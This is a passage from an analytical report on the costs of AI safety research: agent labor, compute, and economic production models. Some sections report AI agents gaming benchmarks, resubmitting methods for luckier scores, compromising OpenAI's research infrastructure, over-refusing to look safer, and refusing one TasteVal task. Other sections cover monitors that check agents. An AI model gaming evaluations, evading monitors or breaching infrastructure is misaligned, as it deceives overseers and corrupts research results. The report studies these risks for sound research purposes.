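Outsiders would need more detailed records to tell the difference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log each workload's GPU-hours, type, user, model and data, and publish totals. They mainly want to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they separate capability research from everything else. In their example, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown. With one, it takes 20%, and customers get 51%.

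The same logs could be used to separate alignment experiments from monitoring if companies agreed on where to draw the line. Projects that serve both purposes, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, would be hard to classify. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to detect a large cut in capability research. But if the error is a share of all compute, it could hide a safety budget as large as the one Anthropic reported, or make one appear where none exists.

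## When AI agents do part of the research

A group that can't hire researchers fast enough can now spend some of its hiring budget on AI agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor and a web browser. The group pays for the tokens the agent uses, so spending on compute buys something close to labor.

A group can buy agent labor for as long as it needs, starting 50 agents in the morning and stopping them in the evening, without recruiting anyone or owing salaries the next month. At $4 an hour, the price in one recent study, $100,000 buys 25,000 agent-hours, or more than 12 working years of 2,000 hours. The same money would employ a nonprofit researcher with a loaded cost of $250,000 for less than five months. However, the agents are unlikely to produce 12 years' worth of research. How well they can replace a researcher, which economists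 measure with the elasticity of substitution, depends on the task.

### Agents against ten alignment failures

The $4 price comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The researchers chose ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), leaking private information and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. For each, they picked a small open model that showed the failure and three to five sets of tests that measured it. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to find a way to train the model that improved its test scores.

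In each run, four agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Five other agents, the automated alignment researchers, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a somewhat newer processor than the H100. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it.

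The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

Share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only one.

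The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, their best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when another AI model invented new situations to provoke the bad behavior.

The methods made the trained models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check on general ability did not flag these declines because it had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

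For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and earned $150 an hour. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost at most $128.

### The cost of the comparison

Five agents working for 48 hours used 240 agent-hours, which cost at most $960. They tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and training each method for half an hour took about 75 H200-hours in total. The human proposals cost up to $33,600 if each of the 28 people worked for eight hours, or up to $36,000 if each of the 30 ideas took eight hours.

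The $960 for the agents covers one failure and the $33,600 for the people covers seven, so the 35-fold difference is not a like-for-like comparison. The next table compares the costs on the same basis, assuming a price of $3.50 per H200-hour. The people's column includes 45 hours of processor time because the researchers trained a model on each human idea three times.

| | Agents, one failure | Agents, seven failures | People, seven failures |
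|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 240 | 1,680 | 224 |
| Cost of that work | $960 | $6,720 | $33,600 |
| Processor time for training | $260 | $1,840 | $160 |
| Total | $1,220 | $8,560 | $33,760 |
| Methods proposed | about 150 | about 1,050 | 30 |
| Cost per method | $8 | $8 | $1,125 |

The agents cost about a quarter as much in total. Their cost advantage per method is far larger, but most of the methods were small variations on one another. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach.

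The table also leaves out most of the human work behind the study. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers. There were at least four benchmarks for each of ten failures, so they read roughly 2,000 items. At two minutes each and $125 an hour, that reading costs about $8,300, nearly as much as the $9,600 spent on agents for all ten failures. If two people with a loaded cost of $250,000 each spent four months building the system, their time cost another $167,000. Other groups can reuse the code, so a second study should be much cheaper.

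Monitoring and evaluation add to the cost. One model checked the code, another compared it with the written description, and a third searched the records afterwards for cheating. Every trained model answered 700 questions on general ability as well as the safety tests. If scoring took as much processor time as training, it would add $260 per failure.

People were also at a disadvantage in the contest because they had to submit an idea without running it, while the agents could see what failed and try again. A second version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, calls the human ideas "one-shot." On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability. With a few hours of testing, people might have fixed some of those ideas.

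The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scores, which makes it look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points, the highest score would be around eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that agents can supply many usable methods cheaply, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than experienced researchers.

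### When agents need more processors

Cheap agents can make experiment compute the larger cost. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on each of two much larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each agent had eight H100s to itself. If those agents also cost $4 an hour, the two kinds of run compare like this:

| | Small model, one failure | Large model, ten failures at once |
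|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 240 | 2,016 |
| Research tokens | $960 | $8,060 |
| Processor time for experiments | $260 | $44,190 |
| Tokens as a share of the two | 79% | 15% |

The second column leaves out the processors that scored the results. In the run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method came 80 hours before the end, and the 112 later attempts produced nothing better. Those 80 hours cost about $25,000. Someone who stopped the run a day after the last improvement would have saved roughly $17,000, far more than a day of their time costs.

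The researchers also tried the method on a commercial model. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best set produced an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the score covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

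### Other prices for an agent's time

An earlier 2026 experiment at Anthropic cost much more per hour. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that got the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

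Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, for tokens and model training. Two people working eight-hour days for a week at $150 an hour would cost $16,800, so the agents were no cheaper, but they got a much better score.

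Unlike the $22 rate, the $4 rate leaves out experiment compute. Adding the H200 time for training raises it to about $5, and adding the same amount for scoring raises it to about $6. The remaining difference could come from the models, token prices or the number of processors each agent used.

OpenAI's researchers appear to use even more expensive agents. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The research organization as a whole used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

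Those figures imply that an agent-hour costs at least $38. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% use at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day, spread over the average researcher's 24.8 daily hours of agent work. One possible reason for the gap is that an agent uses few tokens while waiting half an hour for a model to train, but uses them constantly while writing code.

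| Agents | Cost per agent-hour | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | $4 | Tokens |
| Chen and colleagues, with training and scoring | about $6 | Tokens and estimated compute |
| Wen and colleagues | $22 | Tokens and compute |
| OpenAI's researchers | at least $38 | Tokens at customer prices |

OpenAI didn't publish its researchers' pay alongside these figures. The earlier guess of $1.5 million a year for a researcher at an AI company works out to $6,000 per working day. The median researcher's tokens would add 10% to that, while the heaviest users' tokens would cost more than employing them. The researchers Chen and colleagues hired would earn $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so $7,000 of tokens is nearly six times their pay. OpenAI presumably spends less than the customer price for tokens because it runs its own models.

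Spending at this level is new. Median daily spending per researcher was near zero in February and about $150 in June, according to the software developer Simon Willison's description of OpenAI's chart. Meanwhile, a token price index cited in ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September. If OpenAI's prices followed the index, the median researcher's token use grew about eightfold over the summer.

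A nonprofit researcher who used $600 of tokens every working day would add $150,000 a year to a loaded cost of $250,000. The effect of that spending on research results is hard to estimate. OpenAI reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments, but the company also had more processors than the year before. Over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

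### Research judgment

Models that can carry out experiments may still be poor at choosing them. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) predicted that AI would take over nearly all clearly specified technical work, such as running a known method with given settings, within 6 to 12 months. Open-ended work within one field, such as designing a new test for sycophancy, would take longer. For at least 18 months, people would still have to turn vague worries into precise questions, though AI might double their speed. Decisions about which research directions deserve effort would probably be automated last.

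Africa's argument is based partly on what already holds research back. Three of five research agendas in Africa's group had not yet found the right precise questions, and faster programming doesn't help with that. But Africa admitted that there was little evidence on how well models do this kind of work.

*TasteVal* has since provided some evidence by comparing AI models with human experts at deciding which experiments to run on a research problem. A separate model writes the code for both, and each attempt can use up to 40 H100-hours. On these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts. The uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end favors the model.

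This is a fairer comparison than the one between the agents and the 28 researchers. The experts could run experiments and learn from them, and the benchmark compared the best of at least two expert attempts with the model's average over six. Each attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert paid $119 an hour.

Most of that saving is labor. Work that takes an expert 40 GPU-hours would take the model about 17, which saves only $62 at $2.74 an hour. The same efficiency would save about $294,000 on a large project like the earlier example of training models from scratch, which used 190,000 GPU-hours. *TasteVal* tested models only on a single processor, so nobody knows whether the skill carries over to projects that large.

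The benchmark also gives models a clear score to aim for, which alignment researchers often lack. When Claude Opus 5.0 couldn't see the scoring method or the scores on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, though Africa would expect one. The 0.54 figure is a lower bound for the model, because the experts had seen their scores.

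Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A labeling model found no wholly new component in any of the 540 model submissions it examined, but it found none in the experts' submissions either.

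*TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Epoch AI comes closer by testing models on its own work, including tasks such as planning research projects. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch AI's grading scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

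The two results are compatible. The best model now chooses experiments better than most experts when it is given a fixed problem and a score, but it still produces work that an employer would send back when the job is loosely described. Africa's forecast has held up for choosing questions but looks too cautious about designing experiments. Models are also improving quickly. Efficiency on *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so models have mostly become faster at reaching good results, with slower progress in exceeding them.

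The evidence on human guidance is also mixed. Wen and colleagues found that agents did better when each started with a different broad direction, because otherwise they all tried the same few approaches. Chen and colleagues, using a newer model, gave 30 runs a specific idea from one of the human researchers, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. When five agents each started with a different human idea, they had returned to similar methods after about 20 attempts. An experienced researcher's suggestion about which method to try may already add little on a problem this well defined.

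### Checking the results

Reading 150 of the agents' short papers for an hour each would cost $18,750 at $125 an hour, almost 20 times as much as the agents that wrote them. Even ten minutes each would cost $3,125. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this cost by using benchmarks to judge which methods worked.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this won't work for the most important parts of alignment research. They worry about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is unreliable, such as deciding whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a much more capable one. Training an agent on human approval doesn't solve the problem, because the agent learns to produce work that people find convincing, and the mistakes that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice.

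They also worry about how people will combine the results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and that agents write ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the risk is about 5%, or 50 times higher. Copies of the same model are especially likely to share an assumption. The combined estimate can mislead people even if none of the ten papers contains a mistake.

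This argument holds even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research. Later experiments would expose the mistake in most fields, but in alignment a company might discover it only after releasing a dangerous model.

The experiments with agents already show milder versions of the problem. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their overall score. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. On programming problems, others skipped the weak model and ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and after they blocked them, the agents found new ones.

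Chen and colleagues built stronger defenses against cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported method. However, the rate covers only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

A badly chosen benchmark can mislead people even when the agents don't cheat. In one test, Chen and colleagues had agents try to make a model ignore malicious instructions hidden in its data, but scored them on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% and −12%, so the model had become worse on one of them. The agents had done what the researchers asked, and without the other two benchmarks no one would have known that the problem remained.

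The choice of limits mattered just as much in the week-long runs. The easiest way to make a model seem safer is to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers expected this, so they rejected any method that increased refusals of harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method closed far more of the gap than the eventual winner but failed this check. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a model that scored very well on safety but was less useful.

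The forecast *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates five areas of safety research and five areas of capability research on how easily AI could speed them up. Safety averaged 5.2 out of 10 and capabilities 6.5. Safety scored better on compute, an important factor, because shortages hold it back less, but much worse on the quality of feedback. The author spent about a week on the ratings and averaged them with ratings from chatbots, so the exact numbers mean little.

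Alignment theory came last, with 4.0. That figure now looks too pessimistic for proofs, which are the basis of Resolution's plan for automated theory. It looks more reasonable for deciding whether a theorem is about the right thing.

### Barriers inside organizations

More capable models may not help if an organization can't use them well. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, criticizes the idea that alignment research will speed up automatically as models improve. It argues that structural barriers are a bigger obstacle than a lack of intelligence, and that useful automation depends on institutions that take time to build. Some forecasters, however, expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

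OpenAI's experience fits this view. After discovering on July 20, 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Research teams had to rebuild their workflows, and some experiments stopped even though the models and processors were still there. A small nonprofit without a security team might take much longer to recover.

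Practical obstacles also limit what agents can do. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks, and a safety team whose research resembles misuse could face similar refusals. Africa reports that Anthropic blamed missing context and tools for much of what its agents still couldn't do, and responded by writing more shared documents. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a commercial model, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the idea badly, and fixing that would take engineers who know the company's systems.

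The strongest evidence against the paper's position is that efficiency on *TasteVal* rose about 85-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.5 under nearly the same conditions. For work that already has a good benchmark, intelligence was a limit, and better models removed much of it. Institutions matter more once a team wants to trust the results or use them on a real product.

### Which human work becomes more valuable

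Agents have made it much cheaper to survey earlier research, write code for a known method, tune its settings and try variations against a fixed score. They are also taking over technical support. OpenAI says that several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but that attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

People who can build a trustworthy benchmark have become more valuable, because far more work now depends on each benchmark. A flawed benchmark used to spoil the five results a researcher could produce in a week, and now it can spoil 150 in two days. The winning method will also look especially good, because the agents have searched so hard for whatever scores well. The wasted money is only about $1,200. The greater harm comes if a company believes the result and stops looking for a fix.

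The same is true of people who can tell whether a result will hold up on another model, notice that ten studies share an assumption, or stop a search that is no longer producing new ideas. Models have some of these skills, and *TasteVal* suggests they will soon gain more. For now, the evidence that people do better than models is strongest where nobody has yet written down what a good answer looks like.

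Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for people whose main job is to implement other people's ideas. That is probably right for people who can only follow a specification, but it goes too far if it rules out engineers who can direct agents, since long tasks still often need a person to step in. The conclusion also leaves open how new researchers will develop judgment. Many researchers learned which results to distrust by running experiments themselves, and beginners who hand all of that work to agents may never learn this.

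## How to tell whether people or compute limit progress

Whether work is labor-bound or compute-bound depends on whether spending the next dollar on researchers would add more to output than spending it on compute, which a team's accounts don't show. Economists estimate this with a production function, a formula that relates the inputs of work to its output.

### A high salary share can mean a good split

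The simplest useful formula is the Cobb-Douglas function. For a research team it might be:

R = L^0.8 × C^0.2

R is research output, L is labor and C is compute. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more labor raises output by about 0.8%, and 1% more compute raises it by about 0.2%.

Suppose the team spends $800,000 on people and $200,000 on compute. One percent more labor costs $8,000 and adds 0.8% to output, or 0.1% per $1,000. One percent more compute costs $2,000 and adds 0.2%, which is also 0.1% per $1,000. The next dollar adds the same output whether it goes to people or compute, so the team is neither labor-bound nor compute-bound, even though 80% of its budget goes to salaries.

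The same formula gives different answers for teams that split $1 million in other ways:

| Spending on people | Spending on compute | Gain from $1,000 more on people | Gain from $1,000 more on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $950,000 | $50,000 | 0.08% | 0.40% |
| $800,000 | $200,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| $600,000 | $400,000 | 0.13% | 0.05% |

The team with the highest salary share is compute-bound, and the team with the lowest is labor-bound.

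*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that each input's cost share equals its elasticity if an organization produces its output at the lowest possible cost and doubling every input would double the output. If the organization hasn't found the cheapest mix, its cost shares still reflect what its managers believe about the value of each input. At a small nonprofit, they may instead reflect the funder's beliefs, because a grant can forbid moving money out of salaries.

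Equipment takes between 3% and 20% of research spending in American science and engineering fields. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) use that share to measure how much research output depends on equipment. From work on two computer vision tasks, they estimate that research using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive. Physics is near the top of the range at 15%, but that figure doesn't show that physicists have all the equipment they need, or that they should trade some of it for staff.

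### How easily one input replaces the other

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes how well compute can stand in for labor. A more general formula lets that vary:

R = [aL^ρ + (1−a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L could be researcher-years and C could be GPU-hours. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labor, and its value depends on the units. The Greek letter ρ (rho) can be any number up to 1 and sets how well one input replaces the other. It is easier to interpret after converting it to the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

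σ = 1/(1−ρ)

When σ is close to zero, the work needs both inputs in fixed proportion, as a bus company needs one driver for each bus on the road. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Economists call the inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labor markets in developing economies, cites an estimate of σ between 0.5 and 0.7 for ordinary capital and labor in the United States.

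The value of σ matters most when one input grows and the other doesn't. Suppose labor and compute have equal weight, a team starts with one unit of each, and its compute stays fixed while it adds researchers. Output starts at 1 and rises as follows:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 100 times the researchers | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

If σ is 0.5, output stays below 2 no matter how many people the team hires. The team could hardly detect this limit by doubling its staff, because the three results in the top row are so close.

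The formula also gives the best way to divide a budget. Let w be the price of a unit of labor and r the price of a unit of compute. At the best split, a dollar adds the same amount to output whichever input it buys, which requires:

(a/(1−a)) × (C/L)^(1−ρ) = w/r

The left side is the extra output from one more unit of labor divided by the extra output from one more unit of compute. Solving for L/C and multiplying by w/r gives the ratio of spending on labor to spending on compute:

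wL/rC = (a/(1−a))^σ × (w/r)^(1−σ)

Suppose compute becomes four times cheaper, so w/r is four times as large. With σ at 0.5, the last term grows by 4^0.5, and labor's spending relative to compute doubles. With σ at 2, it grows by 4^(−1), and the ratio falls to a quarter. A team that had divided $1 million in the best way, with GPU-hours at $2.74, would respond like this:

| | People | Compute | GPU-hours |
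|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | $800,000 | $200,000 | 73,000 |
| After, if σ = 0.5 | $889,000 | $111,000 | 162,000 |
| After, if σ = 1 | $800,000 | $200,000 | 292,000 |
| After, if σ = 2 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 730,000 |

The team uses more compute whatever the value of σ. But if σ is low, it soon has enough compute to keep its researchers busy, so it spends the savings on more researchers.

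But the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. That increase would lower the best salary share from 80% to 77% if σ is 0.5, and raise it to 85% if σ is 2. So a team can have good reason to spend a larger share of its budget on compute simply because compute has become more expensive.

A bad split also does more harm when σ is low. If a team has half as much compute per researcher as it should, the next dollar of compute is worth 2^(1/σ) times as much as the next dollar of labor. That is four times as much when σ is 0.5, but only 1.4 times when σ is 2. A team therefore loses much less by misjudging its budget if it can replace a missing experiment with careful thought.

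### What AI companies' choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress by themselves, or whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold them back. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

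The method relies on prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can substitute compute for people will use more compute per person. In logarithms, the relationship is a straight line with slope σ:

ln(C/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated a slope of 2.58. At that value, doubling the price of labor relative to compute would lead a company to use six times as much compute per employee, so the two inputs are strong substitutes.

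They then redefined compute as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. They did this because a company working on large models may need experiments nearly as large as its best model, and those experiments use more compute every year. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that companies need people and large experiments in fixed proportion.

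The two versions differ on whether prices rose or fell. Suppose that over some years a unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest models come to use 100 times as much compute, and a company spends a growing share of its money on compute. If we measure in units of compute, the company is spending a larger share on something that has become cheaper, which suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes. If we measure in frontier experiments, each one now costs ten times as much relative to wages and the company is still spending a larger share on them, which suggests that more researchers can't easily make up for fewer experiments.

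Neither version is clearly right. The data for the raw-compute version are better, but if that version were correct, taking account of model size shouldn't have changed the answer. Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data or method | σ for raw compute | σ for frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
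| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar throughout, but changing how they calculated compute prices lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 would make researchers and compute complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure.

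The weakest figure is the one for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Under that assumption, each company could always run the same number of frontier experiments. Once the second version accounts for training compute, research compute can't vary independently, so only changes in headcount can reveal any substitution between researchers and compute. The headcounts also include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu later contributed to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise concludes that nobody has publicly established how much compute limits frontier AI research.

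Even a precise figure for AI companies might not apply to alignment. These companies were trying to build larger models, so their experiments had to grow with the models to stay useful. Someone studying how a trait passes between two small models can keep using small models and run more tests as compute gets cheaper, which is closer to the raw-compute version. A team that has to test a safety measure on the newest model is closer to the frontier version, and a theorist who runs no experiments fits neither.

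*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways around a compute shortage, such as extrapolating better from small experiments, reducing the compute each experiment uses, and choosing approaches that need less compute. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict full-size results, a company can run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. In alignment, the reliability of small tests is often in dispute, because a small model may be unable to deceive anyone.

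### Adding AI labor to the model

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) models substitution between AI and human researchers. It divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. The tasks are complements, with σ set at 0.61 and a possible range of 0 to 0.83. Those numbers come from an Epoch AI model of automation and aren't measurements of research teams.

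Because the tasks are complements, human work sets a ceiling on output even if AI labor is unlimited. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, weighted by the time they take, the ceiling is:

Highest possible output = L ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks. If σ is zero, people can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. If σ is 0.61, they can get at most about six times as much done as they could without AI, and if σ is 0.83, at most about 59 times as much. Values of σ that Tadepalli considers possible would therefore give a manager very different estimates of how much research tokens can increase the output of a team of ten.

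The paper's main question is whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra compute or people. For that to happen, AI must take over new tasks fast enough, and its running costs must fall fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The condition on running costs was the harder one to meet in 80% of the simulations.

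The only compute in the model is for running AI researchers; compute for experiments is excluded by design. The model can therefore help a team choose between people and research tokens, but the team could reach the model's ceiling on paper while its agents are waiting for processors. The estimate of how quickly AI takes over tasks relies on METR's timed software and research tasks, which may be a poor guide to the less clearly defined parts of alignment.

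### What researchers say limits them

Another approach is to ask researchers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University did this in 2022, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The survey drew on 27,172 US-based researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 3,894 people in technical AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of those who finished it worked in universities.

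When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents said specialized knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. These answers have the same weakness as a salary share, because something, such as electricity, can be essential to a project without being scarce.

A survey question closer to the decision a funder faces asked what respondents would do first with a doubled budget. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

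Heavy users of compute were an exception. They worried more than others about future access, and a lack of compute more often made them change their plans. According to CSET, they also chose compute more often as their top budget priority. This could mean that compute limits ambitious work, or that people who like large experiments always want larger ones.

Researchers also adapt their projects to the resources they have. One respondent wanted more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." Someone who does this for ten years may honestly report that compute has never stopped a project, even though it limited which projects they chose.

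The survey is now mostly of historical interest, because it took place about five months before the release of ChatGPT and covered AI research in general. More recent evidence is thinner. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers what might stop AI from doing research by itself, and compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. One participant called human time "a very key constraint on progress" today, but expected that constraint to disappear once models became good enough. These answers are mostly forecasts, so they can't show whether the balance has changed since 2022.

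Some safety work is limited by something other than researchers or compute. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts in AI safety and ethics named time, funding and good participants as the most direct obstacles to research on human subjects. If a team can't find enough suitable people to judge a debate between two models, adding researchers or compute won't help much.

### Is safety research more labor-bound?

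Many people in the field believe that labor limits safety research more than it limits capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. One argument is that theory and conceptual work make up a larger share of safety research and need little compute beyond research tokens. Another is that capabilities researchers have to show that an idea works at the scale of the next large model, while safety researchers can often study a problem in a much smaller one.

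The published record gives this some support. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* used an AI model to score 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 by how much their main result depended on the most capable models of the time. Only 2.7% needed such models to reach their main result. Another 64.4% used no model or needed only weaker ones. This group included all 43 contributions on theory and 86.5% of those on interpretability, the study of models' internals. The remaining third benefited from stronger models but didn't strictly need them.

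The same data contain evidence for the other side. Of the most cited quarter of papers, 7.3% needed frontier models, and fewer than half didn't need strong models. Work on controlling and monitoring models had the highest share needing frontier models of any subfield, at 8.9%. This makes sense, because researchers can't learn much about guarding against a clever model by testing one too weak to cause trouble.

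Needing a frontier model is different from needing a lot of compute. A team can question a frontier model for a few hundred dollars, while a project like *Deep Ignorance*, whose models were far below the frontier, can cost as much in compute as in salaries. The record also includes only studies that somebody could afford to run. If a shortage of compute stopped the most ambitious experiments, they would be missing from the record, and the field would look less dependent on compute than it is.

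The compute shortage on OpenAI's Superalignment team and the growth in MATS's compute allowance for technical fellows also count against the claim. AI agents could make compute even more of a limit, because experiments become the scarce input if agents make research labor cheap and σ is low.

"Labor" also covers very different kinds of researcher. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows should graduate in 2026. The field therefore has plenty of people who want to do research, but it may be short of people with the research judgment to lead a team or supervise newcomers. If so, a labor-bound team with nine fellows and one busy supervisor would gain little from a tenth fellow but a great deal from a second supervisor.

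*Can we safely automate alignment research?* explains why this shortage could become dangerous. If AI labor greatly speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce humans, safety will fall behind unless it needs little of their time.

The comparison with capabilities research is probably right for the field as a whole, but it is much less useful for a particular budget. Safety could be less compute-bound than capabilities research and still have many projects for which the next dollar should go to processors. The disagreement is largely about how well results from small models carry over to large ones. If they carry over well, a researcher with good ideas and a few processors can do most of the important work. Otherwise, the field needs large experiments that it has mostly been unable to run.

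### Tests a team can run

A team can learn more from its own records than from any estimate for the whole field. One useful record is how long each job waits for a machine and what the researcher does in the meantime. A six-hour wait wastes no one's time if the job starts overnight. But if five researchers each lose an hour a day, at $125 an hour and 250 working days a year, the team loses about $156,000 a year, enough to rent about 57,000 GPU-hours at $2.74 each.

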